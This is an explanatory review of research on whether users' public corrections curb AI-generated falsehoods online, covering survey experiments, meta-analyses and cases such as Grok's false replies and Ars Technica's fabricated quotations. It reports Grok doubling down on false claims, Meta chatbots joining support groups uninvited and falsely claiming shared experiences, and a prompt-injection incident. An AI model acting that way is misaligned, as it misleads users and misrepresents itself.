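# Can peer correction in online communities check the spread of model fabrications?

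## What are peer correction and model fabrication?

In peer correction, an ordinary user of an online community publicly says that another user's post is false or misleading. Researchers have studied it mainly as a response to falsehoods that people write and share. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, now also produce false statements that appear in these communities, and ordinary users are sometimes the first to object.

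One such exchange took place on X in the autumn of 2025. A user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot on the platform, for the source of a video that appeared to show hospital workers restraining and hitting a patient in an elevator. Grok publicly replied that the scene was at Toronto General Hospital in May 2020. "If it's in Canada why do the uniforms have Russian writing?" one user asked. Grok replied that the uniforms were standard for the hospital's security staff. In a *Fact File* article for The Canadian Press (rdnewsNOW, 2025), Marissa Birnie traced the footage to Yaroslavl, Russia, in August 2021. Days after the exchange, Grok told several users that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister since March, had never held the office, and answered their objections with "My previous response is accurate." In both cases Grok posted a correction only after several prompts from users. Birnie's article doesn't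 report how many people read the false replies or how many of them also read the objections, so nobody can tell how much the objectors achieved.

### Peer correction and its audiences

The practice has several names. Bode and Vraga (2021), in *Value for Correction*, wrote of "peer correction". Their later book, *Observed correction* (2025), puts more emphasis on the audience, where an observed correction is a direct, public correction that other people witness. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword*, a set of experiments in three European countries, uses "social corrections" for corrective cues that other users attach to a post. Under any of these terms, the person objecting may be wrong. A reply that calls a true claim false is a miscorrection, and bystanders may find it hard to tell from an accurate correction.

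A correction can reach three audiences. The poster may delete the post, argue, or ignore the reply. Bystanders saw both the post and the correction but wrote neither, and on a busy thread they far outnumber the people arguing. Later readers arrive after the exchange is over, through a search or a link. Surveys tend to sort people's experiences a little differently. *Dynamics of social corrections to peers sharing COVID-19 misinformation on WhatsApp* distinguishes witnessing a correction, receiving one and performing one, and when Bode and Vraga (2021), in *Correction Experiences on Social Media During COVID-19*, asked American adults about all three in March 2020, each turned out to be relatively common. (A false answer in a private chat has no bystanders at all.)

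A case from February 2026 shows why later readers matter. The technology site Ars Technica published an article with several made-up quotations from Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular software library. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh objected that the quotations "never existed" and were now part of a lasting public record. The site pulled the whole article the same day, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, and later admitted in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had produced the quotations. Removal kept new readers from seeing the false quotations on the site, but it also left them little to learn from. A commenter on Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* complained that anyone who had not already read the article would not know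 what was wrong with it.

### Why models fabricate

A model fabrication, usually called a "hallucination", is a false claim, source, quotation or event that an AI model produces without being asked to make one up. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

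They trace such errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a very large body of text. Some facts have no pattern, such as a little-known person's birthday. Nothing else in the text helps to separate the true date from the 364 wrong ones, and a wrong date reads just as smoothly. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. This implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no mistakes.

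Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers compete on give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore averages a tenth of a point by guessing and zero by abstaining. Developers who tune for those scores get models that guess. The guesses tend to be specific, such as a date rather than a season, which makes fabrications look researched.

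*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The other is that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. If the second explanation is right, Grok's eventual retractions deserve some caution, because a model that changes its answer after repeated objections might also do so when the objections are mistaken.

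Fabrication has become much rarer in the best models, at least on tests. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis' benchmark of factual recall, defines the hallucination rate as the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and the next two are 11% and 14%. At 4%, a model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would give wrong answers to one or two of the others. Fabrication is harder to avoid in answers about breaking news and unlabelled clips. In August 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact reported that Grok had mistaken footage of a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT identified the same footage as an apartment block fire on a named street in Tel Aviv, and gave an Israeli outlet and a date for the supposed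 original.

### Fabrications, prompted falsehoods and synthetic media

Whether such errors count as misinformation depends on the definition. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, the communication scholar Anqi Shao (2025) defines misinformation as anything that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the motive. A model's false statement therefore qualifies even though the model has no intent to deceive. Shao then arranges AI-related falsehoods on a ring according to how much control a person had over them. Human control is strong in deliberate deception and badly written prompts. It is indirect when guardrails distort facts, which can happen when developers try to avoid stereotypes and the model misrepresents demographics in the images it generates. Hallucinations are at the top of the ring, where a person typed the question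 but did not choose the false content.

The framework also separates supply from demand. On the supply side, Shao compares training data, the training process and the checks on output to slices of Swiss cheese, where a falsehood gets out when the holes line up. On the demand side, Shao considers individuals, groups and institutions. Fluent and confident wording may win individuals' trust, though Shao calls this speculative and in need of testing. At the institutional level, a hallucination often has no identifiable author or agenda, which may make people less likely to challenge it. That seems plausible for an anonymous web article but less so for Grok, whose name appears on every reply. Shao reports the least about groups, the level that matters most for peer correction. Some communities have resisted hallucinated content, but the broader pattern is unclear.

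Shao's ring is a matter of degree. A simpler test is whether the person wanted a true answer. If they did and got a false one, it is a model fabrication, even if their prompt was careless. If they wanted the falsehood, it is a prompted falsehood. One example, cited in Shao's *Beyond Misinformation* (2025), is the January 2024 robocall in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the Democratic primary. Prompted falsehoods can also appear in a chatbot's own replies. In August 2026, planted instructions led Grok to make false accusations against Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

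Synthetic media are AI-generated images, video or audio. The term covers any motive, so the Biden robocall was both synthetic media and a prompted falsehood. These distinctions matter because most experiments on AI and correction test prompted falsehoods or synthetic media. The task of checking also differs. People checking a video often ask whether a camera recorded it, but to check a fabricated quotation they have to show that nobody said or wrote it.

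### Routes into a community

Some fabrications enter a community when a user pastes in a chatbot's answer. On X's Community Notes, users write short corrections and rate one another's. In November 2024 a contributor drafted a note there objecting that ChatGPT is not a reliable source and may invent an entire response (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). A month later another contributor challenged a post about what an AI model had said, arguing that nobody could assess the claim because the poster had shown neither the output nor the prompt (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). Pasted answers generally have this weakness, because the person who posts one vouches for it but readers cannot see how it was produced.

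A second route is through wholly or partly generated articles that look like journalism. The Ars Technica article was mostly human work. According to Techdirt, the reporter first tried to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog with an AI tool that returned an error because the blog blocks such tools, then used ChatGPT, which made some up. Other sites publish fabricated quotations in bulk. On Techdirt's *hallucinations* page for June 2026, Josh Richman listed five nonexistent people whom a site named News-USA Today had quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

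Chatbots also post directly. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reported that during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, users asked chatbots to verify what they were seeing and received more falsehoods. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) reported that the X account of the chatbot Perplexity posted a false statement the day after the American activist Charlie Kirk was killed that September. AI Incident Database's *Incident 700* records reports that Meta's chatbots entered Facebook support groups uninvited, gave members false information and claimed to share their experiences.

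The last route is the shared image or video. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described a series of AI-made clips of medical robots going out of control, and Lead Stories found a similar wave of invented severe-weather alerts. These are synthetic media that somebody presumably asked a model to make. But a genuine video can also carry a fabrication, as the Yaroslavl footage did after Grok gave it a false location.

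### What has to happen for a correction to check spread

For a peer correction to slow a false claim, someone must notice that the claim is false, someone must reply, other people must see the reply, they must believe it, and all this must happen before most of the sharing is over. If each of these five conditions had an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, all five would be met about a third of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33). The 80% is hypothetical, but it shows how correction can fail most of the time even when each condition is usually met.

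The problem was easy to notice in the video case because the Russian lettering was in plain view. In the Ars Technica case, Shambaugh, the man misquoted, recognised that the words were not his. It took more effort for a stranger. mrandish, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, opened the linked blog, searched it for the last four quotations and found none of them. That took one search because the article linked to its supposed source. Shambaugh thought that digging into every claim you read is an impossible amount of work.

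People who notice an error do not always correct it. Bode and Vraga, drawing on eleven experiments, seven surveys and dozens of interviews, found that many people value correction but are reluctant to correct others. However, many of the people Tang, Vraga and colleagues (2024) surveyed in four countries for *Who reports witnessing and performing corrections on social media* said that they do correct others. Corrections may still get little attention once they are posted. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* cites an observational study in which users ignored 73% of social corrections on Twitter. That figure measures engagement, so it leaves out any bystanders who read a correction and were persuaded by it without responding.

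Correction can also work more directly, by leading the poster to delete the false post. This stops its spread from that point, whether or not any bystander changed their mind. This is roughly what happened at Ars Technica. Timing still matters, because deletion doesn't remove copies that people have already made.

### Belief, intention and actual sharing

Studies of correction measure three outcomes, the most common of which is belief. In *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword*, for example, 6,621 people in the UK, Italy and Germany judged the accuracy of true and false headlines in social media posts. Including true headlines lets researchers measure discernment, the gap between how far people believe true claims and how far they believe false ones. A reply that merely makes readers doubt everything would lower belief in the false claim without widening that gap.

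Other experiments ask people whether they would share a post, or let them choose whether to share it in a simulated setting. Sharing on real platforms is harder to study because researchers need records of what users did and a way to estimate what would have happened without the correction.

Success on one measure may not carry over to another. If people who stop believing a claim never intended to share it, its spread does not change. Sharing can also fall for reasons other than belief. In *Impact of Social Reference Cues on Misinformation Sharing on Social Media*, participants shared less misinformation when they saw a cue that referred to their personal network, and a follow-up analysis suggested that they had come to think others approved less of sharing it. People's stated intentions can also differ from what they do, because they have time to consider accuracy when answering a survey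 but might not take that time while scrolling.

*Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* reviews research with widely varying results. Survey experiments generally find that corrections make beliefs more accurate, and almost never find that they strengthen belief in the false claim. On Facebook, users were more likely to delete a reshared rumour when someone had commented with a link to a fact-check, but large cascades of the same rumours could continue even as such comments accumulated. Some experiments found that users who had been corrected went on to reshare more slanted and toxic content.

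## Do bystanders believe a falsehood less after seeing it corrected?

Bystanders usually believe a falsehood less after seeing it corrected, but the change is small. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments in which participants act as bystanders. Researchers show them a simulated feed and vary whether a correction appears under a false post.

### Early experiments on Zika

In one of their early experiments about the Zika virus, in spring 2016, Vraga and Bode had 136 students at an American university read a simulated Facebook feed. Some saw a post with an invented USA Today story that blamed the outbreak in Brazil on genetically modified mosquitoes. For 48 students, two commenters below the post called the story false and linked to the fact-checking site Snopes and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Everyone then rated their agreement with the claim on a seven-point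 scale. Students who had seen the comments averaged 3.62, compared with 4.07 in a control group of 45. Those who instead saw corrective articles that seemed to come from Facebook's "related stories" algorithm averaged about the same, 3.60.

The gap of 0.45 points was nearly half a standard deviation, which is a lot for two comments. But the groups were small, and the result only just passed the usual threshold for significance on a one-sided test. The control group also hadn't seen the mosquito story, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the comments lowered belief among people who would otherwise have read it uncorrected. It does show that readers who saw the falsehood with two corrections believed it less than people who saw neither.

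In the companion experiments, however, Vraga and Bode found that peers who gave no source did not reduce the misperception on either Facebook or Twitter. In *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media*, Vraga and Bode (2018) found that a single correction from another user had no effect on misperceptions, but one from the CDC did.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

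A later meta-analysis combined 24 tests of corrections of health misinformation on social media, with 6,086 participants in all. On average, beliefs were 0.40 standard deviations more accurate in the corrected groups than in the comparison groups (d = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.55). With an effect of that size, about 66% of corrected people would hold a more accurate belief than the average person in the comparison group.

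That figure is probably too high for peer correction. The 24 tests included corrections from experts and platforms, and those from experts worked better than those from non-experts. The analysis also could not rule out publication bias, which arises when researchers publish successful experiments but not failed ones.

A broader meta-analysis from 2023 seems to contradict it. Across 205 effects on science-related misinformation, the average was d = 0.19, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.43, so the effect might be zero. The research blog Data Colada objected that this average combined two kinds of study that should be kept separate. Some compare corrected people with people who saw only the falsehood, which measures what the correction achieved. Others compare them with people who never saw the falsehood, which measures what the correction failed to undo. Averaging the two is like taking a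 dieter who has lost five of ten pounds, averaging the +5 lost with the −5 still to go, and concluding that the diet did nothing. If the objection is right, the 0.19 is not a good reason to think that corrections fail. The Zika result would also look better, since that study used the second comparison, which is harder for a correction to do well on.

### Three experiments in Europe

Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues ran the three European experiments mentioned earlier between July 2022 and February 2023 (*The Power of the Crowd*, 2025). These were far larger than the experiments on Zika. Each person rated nine posts, some true and some false, on subjects such as vaccines, 5G, climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Fact-checkers had already debunked the false ones. The researchers rebuilt all the posts in a social media simulator and made four versions of each.

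The control version of each post had no comments. The second had one comment that called the post false and another that supported it. The third strengthened the objection. In the UK, the corrective comment had between 100 and 200 likes instead of a handful, and in Italy and Germany there were several corrective comments. The fourth added a link to a fact-check. Each person saw a randomly chosen version of each post, so the same person rated some posts with corrections and some without.

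Real users had written the comments, and most were blunt ("Well, this is a blatant lie"). A few were ambiguous. For example, a reader could take "something deeply deeply fishy about this" as agreement with a conspiratorial post. If readers did so, the corrections would have seemed less effective than they were.

In the first analysis of the data, published in 2024, accuracy ratings of false posts fell by 0.10 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale in eight of the nine combinations of country and corrected version. The ninth, a single correction in Italy, had no statistically significant effect. People also became less willing to like or share the false posts.

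A fall of 0.12 would result if 12 readers in 100 moved down one step, say from "accurate" to "not accurate", and the other 88 stayed where they were. Stöckel and colleagues report that, depending on the post, between 18% and 59% of people believed a false post when it had no comments. So for many of the posts, most believers would still believe the post after reading the correction.

The control posts had no comments, so some of the effect could come from seeing an argument under the post rather than from the correction. A control version with neutral comments would have separated the two.

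In their book, Stöckel and colleagues also examine whether people resist corrections of claims they like. Participants were more likely to believe a false post that fitted their views, such as a false claim about vaccine harms if they already distrusted vaccines. But in nearly every condition, corrections lowered belief by a similar amount whether or not the post fitted their views. Stöckel and colleagues caution that they would not expect a committed vaccine opponent to change their mind about a vaccine post because of some comments. That caution seems right, because an average over many people and topics can hide a minority whose beliefs do not change at all.

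### Weaker results from Brazil, India and the UK

Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*. In March 2021 they surveyed 1,000 people in each of Brazil, India and the UK, who rated six false and three true Facebook posts about COVID-19. A third saw no comments, a third saw a short user correction under four of the false posts, and a third saw the same corrections with a link to a news organisation's fact-check.

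Altay and colleagues concluded that user corrections are "no panacea". In India, belief in the false posts fell by 0.08 points on a four-point scale when the correction had no link and by 0.16 when it had one. The drops were 0.08 and 0.10 in Brazil, and 0.01 and 0.07 in the UK. Only the 0.16-point drop in India was statistically significant.

The two sets of results are closer than they look, because the estimates for Brazil and India are nearly the same size as the European ones but much less precise. Brazil's estimate of 0.10, for example, is compatible with values from about zero to 0.20, a range that includes every significant estimate from the European experiments.

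Much of the difference in precision comes from the designs. In Europe, each person saw posts both with and without corrections, so the researchers could account for some people being more credulous than others. Altay and colleagues compared two separate groups of about 330 people in each country, so differences between people added noise. Their samples could reliably detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. If ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9, which is plausible on a four-point scale, the European fall of 0.12 would be only about 0.13 standard deviations. An effect that small would often have been non-significant in their study.

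The British results are harder to reconcile, because Stöckel and colleagues found falls of 0.10 to 0.13 in the same country. Altay and colleagues suggest a floor effect, meaning that people in the UK believed so little of the COVID-19 misinformation that corrections could hardly lower their belief further. Their percentages imply an average rating of about 0.85 without corrections, on a scale where 0 means "not at all accurate" and 1 means "not very accurate", compared with around 1.4 in Brazil and 1.5 in India. Relative to the average without corrections, the British rating fell by 8.2% when the correction included a link, slightly more than Brazil's 6.9%. Without a link it fell by only 1.2%, which a floor effect alone doesn't explain. This may be noise, since the differences between the three countries were not significant either.

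Altay and colleagues also say that longer comments and clickable links might have worked better. This might help explain why the Zika comments had a larger effect, but it doesn't explain the gap with Europe well, because the comments there were just as short and nobody could click on the links. The novelty of the subject might also help explain the Zika result. The students knew little about Zika, whereas by March 2021 everyone had been hearing claims about COVID-19 for a year. Fabricated quotations and sources are like Zika in this respect, since few readers will have a settled opinion about them.

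Together, the larger experiments suggest that a short correction directly under a false post lowers belief by about a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The effect could be close to zero for claims that hardly anyone believes.

### Why a bare denial has any effect

Surprisingly, a comment like "blatant lie" can reduce belief in a falsehood even though it gives the reader no evidence. In the European experiments, extra likes, extra comments and fact-check links made no consistent difference. Stöckel and colleagues use these results to narrow down the possible explanations.

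Links did not consistently make corrections more effective, and people who score well on tests of careful thinking did not consistently respond most, as we would expect if readers weighed evidence. In the UK and in two of the Italian conditions, corrections had a stronger effect on people who were less easily influenced by others. If readers followed the crowd, we would expect the most easily influenced people to respond most, and several corrections to work better than one.

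Stöckel and colleagues conclude that people process posts and comments quickly and are influenced more by whatever they read last, which psychologists call a recency effect. They reached this explanation by elimination. The corrections always appeared below the post, so the experiments never tested whether the order mattered. They also discuss the possibility that any disagreement may make readers doubt both sides. Under either explanation, a denial should reduce belief in a post whether or not the denial is correct.

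### Miscorrections work about as well

Some participants in the European experiments saw miscorrections under true posts, which reduced belief in those posts by about as much as corrections reduced belief in false ones.

| Country | Type of post | Weaker objection | Stronger objection | With a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | False | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| UK | True | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.17 | 0.10 |
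| Italy | False | Not significant | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Italy | True | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Germany | False | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Germany | True | Not tested | 0.14 | 0.13 |

*Fall in perceived accuracy on a four-point scale, compared with the same posts without comments.*

In the UK, the average across the three versions is 0.11 for both corrections and miscorrections. In Germany, some of the true posts carried the name or logo of a news outlet, such as the public broadcaster's programme tagesschau. Miscorrections still lowered belief in those posts by 0.10.

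Vraga and Bode (2025), in *Correcting What's True*, compared how students responded to one true and one false story that people in a pre-test had found similarly implausible. The true story was that the bite of a "zombie tick" can make you allergic to red meat. The false one was that fluoride in drinking water is reducing public intelligence. Under each story, two users replied that it was completely true or completely false, and linked to fact-checks whose headlines did not show whether the story was true. Replies that called the story false lowered belief in the true tick story as much as in the false fluoride story. They also changed students' intentions, such as whether to avoid fluoridated water.

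Vraga and Bode compared replies saying "false" with replies saying "true" and had no group without replies in the analysis, so part of the difference may come from the endorsements. They also note that research published after they collected their data suggested that fluoride consumed during pregnancy might affect children's IQ, which made the false story less clearly false than they had intended. Both stories also sounded unlikely, which may have made a denial easy to accept. The European experiments are more convincing on this point because they included true posts that most people believed.

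In some versions of the feed in *Correcting What's True*, the person who posted the false story called it "bogus". This had no effect on belief, and roughly a third of the students who saw it thought the poster had said the story was true. A sarcastic caption on a screenshot of a chatbot's mistake might well fail in the same way.

### When corrections improve discernment

If corrections and miscorrections are equally persuasive, their overall effect on discernment depends on how often each occurs. Call the effect of a correction *e*, the share of false posts that receive a correction *c*, and the share of true posts that receive a miscorrection *m*. Average belief in false posts falls by *e* × *c*, which widens the gap between belief in true and false posts, and average belief in true posts falls by *e* × *m*, which narrows it. So:

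change in discernment = *e* × (*c* − *m*)

If the effect is 0.12 points on a four-point scale, and users correct 20% of false posts and wrongly correct 2% of true ones, discernment rises by 0.12 × (0.20 − 0.02), or about 0.02 points. Even if users corrected every false post and no true ones, discernment would rise by only 0.12 points.

Discernment can also rise while users post more miscorrections than corrections, because far more of the news on social media is true than false. In a feed of 950 true posts and 50 false ones, users at the same rates would correct 10 false posts and miscorrect 19 true ones. Discernment would still improve, because it is calculated from separate averages for true and false posts, but a bystander who read the whole feed would see nearly twice as many miscorrections as corrections. The numbers would be equal if users miscorrected only about 1% of true posts. Whether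 this feed leaves people better or worse off depends on what the posts are about, since believing in a fake cure can do more harm than doubting a true story about a celebrity.

The 20% and 2% are made up, and good figures are hard to find. Bode and Vraga surveyed American adults in March 2020 and found that 51.3% of those who had seen COVID-19 misinformation in the past week also remembered seeing someone corrected. But a person needs only one such memory to answer yes, so the share of false posts with a correction could be far lower. Stöckel and colleagues cite a language analysis in which comments under false news were more likely to express disbelief than comments under true news. This suggests that *c* is larger than *m*, but doesn't show by how much.

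The formula also assumes that a correction affects only the post it appears under. But a reader who sees several corrections might become suspicious of everything, or might assume that uncorrected posts are true. Altay and colleagues tested for this and found no significant effect on uncorrected posts. However, their estimates for uncorrected false posts ranged from a fall of 0.06 to a rise of 0.06 for belief and willingness to share combined. Spillovers of that size would exceed the 0.02 gain in the example, and the study was too imprecise to rule them out.

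### What a simulated feed leaves out

In these experiments the correction is easy to see, usually right under the post, and people know that questions will follow. Many still fail to take it in. The students in *Correcting What's True* saw only five posts and had to stay on the page for at least 15 seconds, yet Vraga and Bode found that only 41% could correctly say afterwards what position the replies had taken. On a real platform, many people scroll past without opening the comments. If a quarter of bystanders saw the correction, and it lowered their belief by 0.12, average belief across all bystanders would fall by 0.03.

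Asking people to rate a post's accuracy may also distort the results because, as Altay and colleagues point out, it makes them think about accuracy. They may then pay more attention to corrections than they normally would, but the control group may also become more sceptical, which would shrink the measured effect.

Most of the posters and commenters in these experiments are strangers. LSE's *Expert organizations can be effective in correcting health misinformation on social media* (2017) notes that people may respond differently when the person being corrected is a friend. Stöckel and colleagues expect corrections from friends to carry more weight, which would mean that their experiments understate the effect. That is reasonable when the friend makes the correction, but sometimes the friend posted the falsehood. Real arguments also go on for longer. A poster often comes back to defend the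 claim, and if the last thing people read does count most, that reply might undo the correction.

The evidence on sharing is weaker still, because participants only say what they would do. Altay and colleagues note that most social media users rarely share news or political information. When a sample is made up largely of such people, an average fall in willingness to share is weak evidence about the few who do most of the sharing. Stöckel and colleagues doubt that anyone could run a study that randomly inserts user corrections into people's own feeds. Researchers must therefore rely mostly on platform records, in which the posts that attract corrections may already differ from the ones that don't.

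## Do tone, source and evidence change the effect?

If a blunt denial lowers belief by about a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, a more careful correction might lower it further. Researchers have varied the tone, source and evidence of corrections and mostly found small differences or none. But many of the experiments were too small to detect a difference of a tenth of a point, so a result of "no significant difference" often doesn't rule one out.

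### Tone and style

Real corrections are often angry. In *Angry but Accurate*, Choi and Ferrara (2026) used a language classifier to sort 264,737 tweets about COVID-19 into those that supported a false claim and those that opposed one. The opposing tweets scored higher for sadness, anger and disgust, but the differences were modest. A randomly chosen opposing tweet would be angrier than a randomly chosen supporting one about 55% of the time.

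Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020), in *Do the right thing*, tested whether rudeness makes a correction less effective. They showed 610 people a simulated Twitter feed in which someone had posted a meme claiming that pasteurisation "kills the nutrients in raw milk". One group saw no replies. In the other three, two users replied that pasteurisation doesn't affect the nutrients, and linked to the CDC and the US Food and Drug Administration. The neutral replies gave only the facts. The affirming replies added sympathy ("I know it can be super confusing"), and the rude ones told the poster not to be stupid and called them an idiot. All three pairs of replies lowered belief in the claim, and tone made no significant difference.

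With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.3 standard deviations. That is more than twice the effect of a correction in the European experiments, so rudeness could have made corrections meaningfully less effective without the experiment detecting it. The insults were also fairly mild: participants rated the rude replies only 4.08 on a seven-point scale of incivility. Bode, Vraga and Tully suggest that rudeness might do more harm on partisan subjects. They did find that people who had seen the rude replies thought the original tweet was less civil, although its wording was the same for everyone.

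In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand corrected 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story. The corrections were either direct or hedged, and gave either a simple or a detailed explanation. Neither hedging nor detail made much difference to whether people replied, or to whether they accepted or resisted the correction. Bystanders might respond differently from the people being corrected. Still, the result gives little reason to think that the short corrections in other experiments would have worked much better if they had been longer.

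### Experts, users and crowds

The meta-analysis of 24 tests found that corrections from experts worked better than those from non-experts. *Infodemics and health misinformation*, a systematic review of other reviews, repeats the finding but cites only one review for it. This finding comes from comparing separate studies, and researchers who tested experts may also have chosen different subjects or written more persuasive corrections, either of which could explain the gap. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay and colleagues point out that experiments that vary the source within a single study tend to find that it matters less than the content.

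In May 2020, Vraga and Bode showed 1,596 people a simulated Facebook feed for an experiment reported in *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively* (2021). Four of the six groups saw a World Health Organization (WHO) graphic explaining that a hot bath doesn't raise your body temperature or prevent COVID-19. Either the WHO or an anonymous user posted the graphic, which appeared either as a reply to a false post recommending hot baths or on its own, in a feed without that post.

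Belief that a hot bath raises body temperature was 0.40 to 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale among people who saw the WHO post the graphic than among people who saw nothing on the subject, and 0.26 to 0.30 points lower among those who saw the user post it. The difference between the two sources was not significant, either immediately or a week later.

This is weak evidence that the source doesn't matter. The WHO's correction worked better in both placements, by about 0.15 points on average, with a margin of error about as large. The graphic also carried the WHO's name in every version, so the user was passing on an expert's correction rather than writing one. Vraga and Bode suspect that this is why the user's correction worked so well. In their earlier experiment with the CDC, a single user's correction had no significant effect but the CDC's did, and the CDC's correction worked slightly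 less well when a user repeated it. Users can probably borrow an expert's authority by sharing the expert's own material.

Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, compared Reuters-style fact-checks with ones in the style of Community Notes. They showed 102 X users four false and two true posts about homelessness, first without a fact-check and then with one. Confidence in the false posts, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 7.6 points with the notes and by 6.2 points with the Reuters-style fact-checks. Neither style significantly changed users' willingness to retweet the false posts.

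Vu and Saling conclude that crowdsourced fact-checks can be as effective as those from experts. They may be right, but their study is too small to establish this. Based on their test statistic, the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 points in favour of the notes to about 4 points in favour of Reuters, and the whole effect was only 6 to 8 points. They also had no group that rated the posts twice without seeing a fact-check, so part of the fall in ratings may come from answering the same question again.

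*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a small experiment on a chatbot's own errors, also found no significant difference between sources. Belief in the chatbot's false statements fell by similar amounts whether the chatbot, an expert or a webpage corrected them. The chatbot kept more of its credibility when it corrected itself.

### Bots and longer exchanges

*Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation* (Tang, Burston and colleagues, 2025) compared a human corrector with a bot in a simulated Reddit thread. The study recruited 1,576 American parents whose children had not had all their doses of the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that can cause cancer. A user in the thread claimed that the vaccine increases the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases. Either another user or an account called "AI_checker"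 posted a correction in identical words.

Some parents saw a longer thread in which a new user claimed that children who aren't having sex don't need the vaccine. In one version, nobody answered this second claim. In the others, the bot repeated its earlier correction, the bot answered the new claim directly, or a user answered it directly.

| What parents saw | Autoimmune claim | "Not having sex" claim |
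|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.26 | 3.58 |
| One claim, corrected by the bot | 3.53 | Not compared |
| One claim, corrected by a user | 3.34 | Not compared |
| Second claim, unanswered | 3.46 | 3.60 |
| Second claim, bot repeats itself | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Second claim, bot answers it | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| Second claim, user answers it | 3.50 | 3.61 |

*Average accuracy of parents' beliefs about each false claim, from 1 to 5. Higher numbers are more accurate.*

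Parents who saw the bot correct a single claim had significantly more accurate beliefs than parents who saw nothing, while those who saw the user correct it did not. The difference between the bot and the user was not significant, so the result doesn't show that bots are better correctors. Many parents also hadn't noticed the source, since only 46% to 60% could correctly say who had posted the first correction.

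The experiment also doesn't show that the user's correction failed. Every group that saw the autoimmune claim also saw a correction, so nobody knows how much harm the claim would have done by itself, and the user's correction may have undone all of that harm.

Tang and colleagues conclude that beliefs became resistant to change once the second false claim appeared, but the averages suggest a milder effect. After the longer threads, beliefs about the autoimmune claim were still 0.16 to 0.24 points more accurate than in the group that saw nothing, compared with 0.27 after the bot's single correction. These smaller differences were no longer significant, but most of the benefit may have remained. Corrections of the second claim had no measurable effect, but there was little to correct, since parents who saw that claim go unanswered believed it no more than parents who never saw it.

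The thread also contained little argument, because the second user effectively conceded the first point ("even if it doesn't cause MS") and changed the subject. A poster who came back to defend the original claim might weaken the correction more.

### Links, likes and explanations

Links to fact-checks have added little in the experiments that tested them. In Brazil, India and the UK combined, corrections with a link lowered belief by 0.05 points more than corrections without one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). The links came with a preview showing the fact-check's headline and the news organisation that published it. Altay and colleagues conclude that a link is unlikely to make user corrections much more effective. That seems right in absolute terms, but corrections without a link lowered belief by only about 0.06 points on average across the three countries, so an extra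 0.05 would nearly double the effect.

The European experiments make a benefit of that size less likely. In the UK and Germany, one version of each false post had the same comments as the "stronger objection" version plus a link, so comparing the two isolates the link's effect. Corrections with the link lowered belief by 0.02 points less than those without it in the UK, and by 0.02 points more in Germany.

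Extra likes did not help much either, but participants may hardly have noticed them. On a five-point scale, British participants rated the support from other users at 2.77 for a comment with ten likes and 3.02 for one with 184. Several corrective comments are harder to overlook, and they worked somewhat better than a single one in Italy and Germany, but the differences were not consistently significant.

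Badrinathan and Chauchard tested an even simpler correction in *'I Don't Think That's True, Bro!' Social corrections of misinformation in India* (2023), an online experiment with about 5,100 people. They were interested in encrypted messaging apps, where corrections have to come from other users. According to ThePrint's account of the results, any correction made people significantly less likely to believe the false message, and "I don't think that's true, bro" did about as well as corrections that drew on fact-checks from credible sources.

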